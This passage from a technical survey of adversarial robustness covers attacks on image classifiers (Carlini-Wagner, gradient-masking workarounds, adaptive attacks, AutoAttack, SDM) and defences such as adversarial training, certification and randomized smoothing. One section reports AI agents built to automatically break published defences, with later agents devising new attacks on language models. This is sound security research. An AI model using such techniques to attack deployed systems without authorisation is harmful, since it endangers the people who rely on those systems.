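In the two-class linear classifier, the gradient of the logit gap is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors at every input, with no factor of 1 − p₁ to shrink it. In a deep network this gradient varies with the input, but the softmax does not shrink it.

Carlini and Wagner built versions of the attack for three measures of the change to an image: the L2 norm, the L-infinity norm and the number of changed pixels. In one extreme case on ImageNet, they made a network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which shifts its brightness by one level.

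### Defensive distillation

These attacks broke defensive distillation. Its designers train a network with a softmax that divides every logit by a constant T, then use the network's output probabilities on the training images as "soft" labels to train a second network of the same design. The second network also uses the division during training, but not afterwards. The designers hoped that the soft labels would prevent overfitting, and with it the blind spots that some researchers blamed for adversarial examples.

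In early tests, defensive distillation reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. New attacks then found adversarial examples for 100% of images, on both distilled and undistilled networks.

Removing the division explains most of the difference. Suppose T is 100 and the second network learns to make the correct class's logit 5 higher than the other's after the division, which gives a confidence of 0.993 with two classes. The raw logits then differ by 500. Without the division, the wrong class has a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. Single-precision arithmetic cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the two probabilities as exactly 0 and 1. The factor 1 − p₁ is then 0, and so is the gradient that an attack on the cross-entropy loss uses. A targeted attack that computes the target's probability and then takes its logarithm also fails,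 because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. The difference between the logits still has a usable gradient, and an attacker who divided the logits by 100 would have recovered a usable cross-entropy as well.

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. They made high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network, and these transferred to the distilled one. They recommend this as a simple test for any new defence.

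### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. In their 2018 study of "obfuscated gradients", Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguished three ways this happens and gave a way to attack each.

Some defences include an operation with no useful gradient. For instance, rounding each pixel to the nearest tenth turns 0.34 into 0.3, and a tiny change to the pixel doesn't change the result. The attacker can apply the rounding when computing the network's output but ignore it when computing gradients. This works because a rounded image is close to the original.

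Other defences use randomness. If the network resizes each image by a random amount, the gradient from one run may be wrong for the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many runs. A third group of defences passes the image through a long computation, such as repeated clean-up by another network, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker avoids this computation by searching over different variables.

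The study examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference that were said to resist white-box attack but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, though Carlini and colleagues later credited the study with breaking eight defences.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also listed signs that a defence is masking its gradients. Each is a result that should be impossible if the attack is working properly:

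- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, although the iterative attack can reach every point that the one-step attack can.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, which has strictly more information.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- An unlimited budget does not bring the success rate to 100%.

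The last sign is easy to check with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then get more than 10% of CIFAR-10 images right, so a much higher reported accuracy means the attack has failed. A defence can pass all five checks and still be weak, because they detect only some of the ways an attack can fail.

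### Adaptive attacks

Evaluators responded by calling for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. For example, if a defence adds a detector that rejects suspicious images, the attacker adds a term to the loss that keeps the detector's score low. Running standard PGD on the classifier alone would leave the detector untested.

By 2020, most designers of defences accepted this principle, and many reported adaptive attacks of their own. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen such defences from leading machine-learning conferences and broke them all. The designers' own adaptive attacks had been too weak. There was no general method for designing stronger attacks, because each defence had a different weak point, but the attacks that succeeded were often simpler than the designers' own. Carlini and colleagues, drawing on the same study, add that a defence's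 code helps an attacker more than the paper's imperfect description of it. The pattern recurred with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks that broke twelve defences, most of them with success rates above 90%.

Researchers who set out to break defences choose ones that look breakable or interesting, so the thirteen out of thirteen broken here do not give a reliable estimate of how many published defences fail. The failures do show that peer review and the defenders' sincere attempts to break their own work were not enough to catch them.

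### AutoAttack

Designing a good adaptive attack takes expertise and time. In 2020, Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that serves as the same minimum test for every defence. It has no settings for the evaluator to tune, which removes the risk of tuning them badly.

The first is Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. In the one-pixel example above, halving the step size from 2 to 1 would let it move from d = 2 to the peak at d = 3.

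The second is APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 9, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, the ratio is −5/8. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the ratio is still −500/800 = −5/8. The inflated logits of defensive distillation would therefore not change it.

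The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest alteration that reaches the decision boundary. It repeatedly approximates the boundary by a flat surface and moves towards it, with a bias towards the original image. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can expose a defence that merely masks them. It changes randomly placed square patches and keeps a change if the loss improves.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Durgule notes that many models previously considered reliable performed significantly worse under this stricter test.

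Even so, the result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues point out. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack may have missed a perturbation that fools the classifier. Checking every perturbation is infeasible because, at a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of one image. Adding another attack can only lower the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged. A lower bound requires a proof that no allowed perturbation fools the classifier, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes such proofs as substantially harder to obtain in practice.

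### High loss without a wrong answer

Cross-entropy can also mislead an attack when its gradients are perfectly usable. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give the example of two altered versions of one image, both within the 8/255 budget:

| | Probability of correct class | Highest wrong class | Cross-entropy loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | Still correct |
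| Second version | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | Wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first version, although only the second is an adversarial example. In the first, the remaining probability is spread over nine wrong classes, and the correct class is still the most likely. The first version has a predictive entropy of about 2.01 nats, close to the ten-class maximum of 2.303, while the second has an entropy of about 1.04. In this case, maximising cross-entropy mostly makes the network uncertain and doesn't cause a misclassification.

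Liu and colleagues call such images "high-loss non-adversarial examples" and put their frequency at 1.5% to 3%. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD failed on 190 images for which the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded. The loss was on average 0.105 higher for PGD's failed versions of these images than for the successful Carlini and Wagner versions.

Their own attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), aims to maximise the probability gap between the most probable wrong class and the correct class. They found that maximising this gap directly tended to get stuck at local maxima, so SDM works in stages. The first stage only lowers the correct class's probability. In each later stage, the loss rewards a larger gap and also penalises the probability of the class that ranks second, then third, and so on, to leave more probability for the leading wrong class. Each stage starts from the image the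 previous one produced. A run of 500 steps has four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps in each stage.

Liu and colleagues tested SDM on networks defended by four forms of adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an attack perturbs anew at each step. The table shows measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, converted from their success rates. VAT is the plain form, and the other three are later refinements.

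| Attack | VAT | MART | HAT | LOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.45% | 51.53% | 53.09% | 54.90% |
| APGD | 42.72% | 50.63% | 52.34% | 54.04% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 43.72% | 46.30% | 49.37% | 50.72% |
| SDM | 41.21% | 45.57% | 47.08% | 48.96% |
| AutoAttack | 41.30% | 44.90% | 46.76% | 48.61% |
| AutoAttack with SDM in place of APGD | 40.98% | 44.65% | 46.22% | 48.20% |

The refinements seem to improve robustness less under AutoAttack than under PGD. MART beats plain adversarial training by 8.1 points under PGD but by 3.6 under AutoAttack, and LOAT's advantage shrinks from 11.5 points to 7.3. PGD ran for 500 steps here, so the difference is unlikely to be due to too few steps.

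SDM clearly beats PGD on the three refinements, but the much older Carlini and Wagner attack also beats PGD there, by about 4 to 5 points. Much of SDM's advantage therefore probably comes from comparing the correct class with its closest rival, which Carlini and Wagner were already doing in 2016. SDM's more distinctive benefit is that it needs much less computation than AutoAttack. Over CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, its success rate is on average 0.25 points lower than AutoAttack's, but it uses only 15% to 20% of the computation. The saving was larger on a large ImageNet network, where SDM reached a success rate of 70.31% in 3.12 hours and AutoAttack reached 70.52% in 111.92 hours.

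Liu and colleagues' results contradict their claim that SDM is the strongest single attack at every budget they tried. On CIFAR-10, APGD is slightly ahead at budgets of 16/255 and above, for instance by 92.93% to 92.63% at 16/255. They chose SDM's schedule of cycles and stages by testing it on some of the defences and datasets used in the comparison. This may not have helped SDM much, since the competing schedules differed by less than 0.2 points on average at 20 and 50 steps.

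### The path of an attack

Evaluators usually look only at the last image an iterative attack produces. Durgule asked whether examining the whole series of images would reveal more about a network's robustness. He used a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale pictures of clothing, so the budgets are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10. He trained one version of the network normally and two adversarially, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. To measure robust accuracy, he ran 20 steps of PGD from three random starts and counted the worst result for each image.

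| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded single PGD runs on 3,000 correctly classified images per network, with a budget of 0.1. The average losses of the two adversarially trained networks rose in nearly the same way and ended 0.052 apart, but their robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 differed by nearly 60 points. He concludes that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a network is.

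That comparison is uneven, because the loss curves come from attacks at 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks at 0.2. At 0.1, the two networks' robust accuracies are only 2.3 points apart, so one would expect similar loss curves. The experiment does show that behaviour at one budget can be a poor guide to behaviour at a larger one.

The gradient directions differed more. Early in the attack, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the network trained at 0.2 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The network with less consistent gradients was more robust, so an evaluator cannot treat erratic gradients as proof of masking or smooth gradients as proof of robustness.

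Durgule prefers to measure the number of steps before the prediction first becomes wrong. The normally trained network misclassified most images at the first step, while the network trained at 0.2 classified many correctly through all 20 steps. The measure clearly separates the normal network from the other two. It is less certain how well it can separate the two adversarially trained networks, because their robust accuracies are close at the budget used.

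### Automating the attacker

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defence. To automate adaptive evaluation, a program would have to read an unfamiliar defence and devise an attack for it. Carlini and colleagues built the AutoAdvExBench benchmark to test whether AI agents, language models that can run code and edit files, can do this.

They began with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted over ten years to a large preprint server, and narrowed them to 211 that definitely described defences with public code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours of effort. The final set has 51 working implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified defences from a Google self-study course. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget (8/255 for CIFAR-10). A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images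 falls below half its accuracy on the unaltered ones.

This criterion is convenient, but it does not measure whether the designers' claims about a defence were false. A network with 84% accuracy on unaltered images and 41% robust accuracy would count as broken even if its designers had claimed 41%. Carlini and colleagues also warn against treating a success on the benchmark as a definitive break, because they simplified some of the defences and may have chosen poor settings for others.

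General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built a specialised agent that follows the same steps as a human attacker. It gets the defence to run on an image, makes it differentiable, tries one fast gradient step, and extends that to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, the agent got 31 of the 51 real defences to run and made 22 differentiable. The single gradient step worked on 13, and the full attack broke 11.

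Many of the failures came from gradient masking. For an operation with no slope, the agent once wrote a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the image's pixels. The code ran without error, but the gradient did not point towards adversarial examples. The agent never found the correct fix when a defence's gradients were misleading in this way. The models also failed to break any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions missing from that version.

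Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defences but only 13% of the real ones. In the later conference version of the benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the simplified defences and 30% of the real ones, and that the best combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. From the older Claude model to the newer one, the rate on real defences more than doubled while the rate on simplified ones rose by only four percentage points, so simplified defences are a poor way to track the ability to break real ones.

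These figures describe models from 2025 or earlier and probably understate what current agents could do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with access to more than 30 earlier methods devised new algorithms for attacking language models, and these outperformed the existing ones. *Claudini* proposes making this kind of automated search the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

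## Training and certifying robust image classifiers

Adversarial training has held up far better under later attacks than most defences published around the same time. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that got 45.8% of test images right under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with the stronger AutoAttack, lists their method at 44.04%, less than two percentage points lower.

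### Training on attacked images

Mądry and colleagues look for network weights θ that solve a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximisation is an attack on one image, and the outer minimisation is training on the results. A cross-entropy loss below ln 2 means the correct class has more than half the probability. If the inner maximum for an image is below ln 2, no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify it. But PGD only approximates the maximum, so a low training loss is evidence of robustness rather than proof.

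The training loop for CIFAR-10 is short:

1. Take a batch of training images and start each at a random point within the budget.
2. Run PGD against the network's current weights, using 7 steps of 2 brightness levels each.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Discard the altered images and take the next batch, because the adjusted network has different weak points.

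Changing the weights in step 3 also changes the worst perturbation, but Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring this when computing the gradient, provided the loss is smooth. For example, the loss 2θδ − δ², with one weight θ and one pixel change δ, is greatest at δ = θ, where it equals θ². The slope of this worst-case loss at θ = 3 is 6. Holding δ at 3 and differentiating the original formula with respect to θ gives 2δ, which is also 6. Deep networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

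Robust classification also requires a larger network. The decision boundary has to stay outside a box around each image, so it needs a more complicated shape than a boundary that only separates the images. On MNIST, very small networks that could learn the digits with ordinary training predicted the same class for every image under adversarial training. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made their network ten times wider. It reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

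### Cheaper training and sudden collapse

Every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that the usual 10-step attack makes each training iteration use nine times as much compute.

An obvious way to reduce computation is to train on examples made with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets the network overfitted to these examples and had no robustness to PGD. Later researchers got better results by adding a random start. RobustBench lists one such method from 2020 at 43.21% robust accuracy, with a much smaller network than the one in Mądry and colleagues' entry.

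One-step training remains prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to nearly zero while accuracy on one-step examples stays high. A network can lower its training loss by bending the loss surface so that one full-sized step overshoots the peak, as in the earlier example where a pixel change of d levels altered the loss by 6d − d². The training loss is then very low because the training examples are no longer adversarial.

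A larger perturbation budget makes this more likely. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares 10-step PGD training with "free" adversarial training, which saves time by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. At four increasing budgets, the PGD-trained network's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.95%, 33.30%, 22.29% and 11.48%. The free method scored 40.23% and 28.04% at the two smaller budgets and 0% at the two larger ones.

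Settings that work on one dataset may fail on another. In *SORA* (2026), a model trained with the one-step method N-FGSM correctly classified 74.86% of unaltered images from PathMNIST, a set of small tissue images, but only 1.90% under AutoAttack. The paper's own one-step method scored 33.64 percentage points higher under attack.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that collapsed in half of its runs on CIFAR-10. With a guard that monitors training for signs of collapse, none of four runs collapsed, and their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, 0.46 points above the best earlier fast method in the paper's comparison. The guard probably works, since four runs with even odds of collapse would all avoid it by chance only one time in sixteen, but four runs is a small sample.

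### The cost in ordinary accuracy

In 2019, Hongyang Zhang and colleagues split a classifier's robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of unaltered images that it misclassifies. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary. Based on RobustBench's figures, Mądry and colleagues' entry has a natural error of 12.86% and a boundary error of about 43.10%.

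Reducing one part can increase the other. Suppose inputs lie on a line divided into segments of length ε that alternate between two classes. A perfect classifier has 100% accuracy on unaltered inputs but 0% robust accuracy, because a move of ε always reaches the next segment. A classifier that gives every input the same label has 50% accuracy on both measures. But Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that the closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes are about 0.21 apart in the L-infinity norm, nearly seven times the usual perturbation limit. In principle, a classifier could be both accurate and robust on these images, so the trade-off seems to come from what networks manage to learn.

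Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, puts the trade-off into the loss:

L = −ln p(y | x) + β · max KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predicted class probabilities before and after an allowed perturbation. The number β sets the weight of this stability term. The table compares two networks on one image with two classes, assuming the same perturbation is worst for both losses.

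| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct class, unaltered | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Probability of correct class, worst perturbation | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mądry and colleagues' loss | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| TRADES loss, β = 5 | 1.24 | 0.46 |
| TRADES loss, β = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Mądry and colleagues' loss depends only on the perturbed image, so it can't distinguish networks A and B. The TRADES loss is lower for B, which is less confident but more stable, when β = 5, and lower for A when β = 0.5.

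Papers on robust training usually don't report how accurate the same network would be without it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 RobustBench models. The 98 CIFAR-10 models trained for the 8/255 budget averaged 87.49% accuracy on unaltered images, 7.59 points below ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The gap was 17.47 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet, where the budget was 4/255. About half of the 186 comparisons use a related design because no figure exists for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 13.96 points and the CIFAR-10 gap rises slightly, to 7.92.

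Bunzel also compares the robust models with the best ordinary classifier on record, which scores 99.50% on CIFAR-10. The average gap is 12.01 points, larger than in the matched comparison, but it reflects differences between designs as well as the accuracy lost to robust training. The matched comparison probably underestimates that loss, since many of the robust models trained on extra data.

### What raised the leaderboard scores

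TRADES scores 53.08% on RobustBench, nine points above Mądry and colleagues' entry with the same network design, but its accuracy on unaltered images is about two points lower. Most of the gain in robustness probably does not come from the new loss, since plain PGD training on the same design reached 51.84% under AutoAttack in *ExGrad* (2026). *ExGrad* used test-set accuracy to choose the best point in training, which makes its figure slightly too favourable, but this choice matters a great deal in adversarial training. Rice and colleagues showed in 2020 that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines while the training loss keeps improving, and that stopping early matched the gains of most newer methods, including TRADES.

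This overfitting suggests that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues added half a million unlabelled photographs, labelled them with an ordinary classifier and reached 59.53% robust accuracy. In a more direct comparison from 2020, Gowal and colleagues' largest network scored 57.14% without extra photographs and 65.87% with them.

Generated images worked as well. The entries below all use that same network design, WideResNet-70-16, but differ in other training details.

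| Year | Data added to CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 1 million generated images | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The 2023 entry, by Wang and colleagues, used half as many images as its predecessor and scored 4.6 points higher. The images came from a newer diffusion model, a type of generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The extra data also raised accuracy on unaltered images, so more data eases the trade-off that TRADES adjusts. Generated images can also partly make up for a small network. A PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million of them scored 58.50%, more than the far larger WideResNet-70-16 scored without extra data.

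Peng and colleagues then changed the network's design and reached 71.07%. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%, with 93.68% on unaltered images. RobustBench ranked their network first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranked it first in June. RobustBench depends on submissions, so it may be missing a better network.

MeanSparse added an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network and scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent improvement. RobustBench also accepts adaptive attacks from outside evaluators. One such attack replaced the gradient of the added operation with a more useful one and cut the score to 73.10%, below that of the original network. Bunzel's ranking, which uses only AutoAttack scores, still puts MeanSparse first.

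Robust classifiers have progressed much less on harder datasets. Wang and colleagues' 2023 network had the best robust accuracy for CIFAR-100 in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, at 42.66%.

### Scaling laws and a human comparison

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether scale alone would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted their results with

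L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

Here L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. B and E depend on how closely the generated images match real ones, so better generators lower both the loss at a given size and E.

With good generated images, the fit implies that N and D should increase at about the same rate. For a hundred times more computation, the network should have roughly nine times as many weights and train on eleven times as many images. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with less than a third as many weights on more images, and it scored 71.59%, about a point higher. The 73.71% network used more computation, with 300 million unique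 generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

The fitted curve levels off near 90% accuracy even with perfect generated images. Reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. These estimates extrapolate to up to a billion times more computation than the largest training run used. Two variants of the formula gave similar limits, which lends the estimates some support, but both assume that the curve keeps its shape.

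Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether people could do better than 90%. Three members of the research team tried to classify the altered versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. On average, they got about 64% right. If people would also get the other 7,371 images right, human accuracy is 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted limit. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, got 44.12% of the 2,629 right.

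Some of the errors occurred because the attack had made the original class unrecognizable. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid because neither two of the four participants nor one confident human could recover the original label. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so a perturbation within the 8/255 budget had in effect changed the object shown. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

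The close match between 90.46% and the predicted limit may be partly luck. The sample was only three team members, and the images were hard to begin with, as the network misclassified 632 of the 2,629 before any attack. The attack also targeted the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that people might do worse against perturbations optimised for human vision. Even so, *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) uses 90% as its threshold for human-level robustness.

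A network that matched people's score would not necessarily classify images the way they do. Salvatore and colleagues examined 18 networks of varying robustness and found that even the most robust ones confidently assign classes to vast numbers of images that people would not recognise.

### Proving that no perturbation works

An attack can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certified accuracy gives a lower bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which a verifier proves robustness to every allowed perturbation.

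One way to get such a proof is to pass ranges through the network instead of single values. If pixel a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and pixel b between 0.1 and 0.3, then the score 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1 and is positive for every allowed image. But the method ignores how values depend on each other, so it computes a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for a − a, which is always 0. These overestimates accumulate over many layers, and the final range may be too wide to prove anything. Training can keep the ranges narrow, but this restricts what the network can learn.

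RobustBench includes one network trained this way. It classifies 44.73% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. At the 8/255 budget, its accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack and its provable accuracy is 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. The true robust accuracy of the network at the top of the table is not known this precisely. In 2021, Bohang Zhang and colleagues raised certified accuracy at this budget to 40.06% with networks whose units measure L-infinity distances. That is still lower than the score of Mądry and colleagues' entry under attack, so requiring a proof still means accepting a lower score.

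### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, works with networks of any size because it uses only the network's predictions. It makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them, and returns the most common class. Small changes to the image barely alter the distribution of noisy copies, so they can barely alter how often each class is predicted.

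To turn this into a guarantee, let p_A be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the winning class A, and p_B the probability for the runner-up B. Suppose an attacker shifts the image by δ, with L2 norm r. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst case is that the copies assigned to A are the ones that the shift makes least likely. These copies all lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the shift moves the noise distribution directly towards the other side.

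Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary bell curve. Let Φ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Before the shift, the boundary for A lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the centre, and the shift moves the centre r/σ standard deviations closer. The probability of A is then at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ )

By the same reasoning, the probability of B is at most

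Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ )

A stays ahead as long as the first of these is larger than the second. Since Φ always increases, that means Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the inverse normal values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the certified radius is R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. At a distance of 0.3, class A still has a probability of at least 0.75. At a distance of 0.64, both classes have a probability of 0.5 in the worst case.

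Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so the certifier estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a lower confidence limit with a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The number of samples caps the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p_A is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger radius but also hides the object, which lowers accuracy.

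On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model before passing it to a standard classifier. In 2024, Chen and colleagues used a diffusion model as the classifier and reported certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 above 70% at a radius of 0.5 and above 80% at 0.25. By comparison, the 20 CIFAR-10 models trained for an L2 budget of 0.5 in Bunzel's survey average 76.36% accuracy under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy is much closer to accuracy measured under attack for the L2 norm than for the L-infinity norm.

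These radii are small when the change is spread over a whole image. An ImageNet input of the usual size has 150,528 values, so an L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly moves each value by about a third of a brightness level. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 ball would need a radius of 1.74 to contain every change allowed by an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

A certificate also covers only the chosen kind of change. It does not protect against a small rotation, which can have a very large L2 norm, or against a change of camera. It also guarantees that the label stays the same within the radius, even when the label should change. If a perturbation within the radius turned a picture of a horse into one of a deer, a certified classifier would still label it "horse". Some of Bartoldson and colleagues' images suggest that such a change is possible at larger distances.

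### Diffusion purification

Cleaning an image with a diffusion model can also serve as a defence, though without a proof of robustness. In 2022, Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which adds moderate noise to the input, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise is meant to mask the adversarial perturbation while leaving enough of the image for the model to restore. The classifier needs no adversarial training, and the same purifier should work against unforeseen kinds of attack.

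Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, well above the roughly 66% of the best adversarially trained networks at the time. But purification involves randomness and a long computation, two of the features that had caused gradient masking in earlier defences. Storing every step for backpropagation takes a lot of memory, so their evaluation reconstructed the intermediate images approximately, which made the gradients less accurate.

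In 2023, Lee and Kim attacked the defence again, using gradients computed through a shortened version of the purification process and averaged over several random runs. Robust accuracy on the same kind of classifier fell to about 47%. The same year, Kang and colleagues published DiffAttack, which applies an extra loss at intermediate steps of the purification. They reported that it reduced robust accuracy by more than 20 points compared with earlier attacks.

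Successful attacks are also hard to count, because a random defence may classify the same image differently from one run to the next. If an altered image fools the classifier in 20% of purifications, a test with only one attempt will usually record a failed attack. An attacker who can submit the image ten times has a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of succeeding at least once. Kassis and colleagues raised this objection in 2024, along with errors in how earlier evaluations computed gradients. Taking a majority vote over many purifications helps somewhat, but multiplies the computation needed for each prediction.

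RobustBench excludes classifiers that rely on randomness or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, unless they have provable guarantees. DiffPure therefore has no standardised score to compare with those of adversarially trained networks, and figures from different papers are hard to compare.

### Several kinds of perturbation at once

Adversarial training protects mainly against the perturbations used in training. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained against L-infinity perturbations, kept good accuracy under L2 attacks. The following year, Schott and colleagues found that the network was highly vulnerable to L2 attacks and that the gradient attacks had not revealed this.

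Joint adversarial training uses several attacks. The simplest versions attack each image in every way and train either on the perturbation with the highest loss or on the average of the losses. This tends to work less well when the attacks are very different. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, combined L-infinity perturbations with an attack called ACE, which shifts the colours of the whole image. On CIFAR-100, different training methods gave these accuracies:

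| Method | L-infinity attack | Colour attack |
|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% |

RAMP does as well against the L-infinity attack as a network trained for that attack alone, but it has almost no resistance to colour changes. MNG resists colour changes but is weak against the L-infinity attack.

Xie and colleagues explain the conflict through the input gradient. To tell classes apart, a network's gradient must have some minimum component along an informative direction u, and the shortest such gradient points along u itself. To be insensitive to a colour change, the gradient must also be at right angles to the direction of that change. If u is 30° from the colour direction, only half of u's length is at right angles to it, so the gradient must be twice as long to keep the same component along u. For a small L2 budget, the damage an attack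 can do is roughly the budget times the gradient's length, so it doubles as well. This first-order argument assumes complete insensitivity to the colour change, so it shows why the two goals can conflict but not how much they must.

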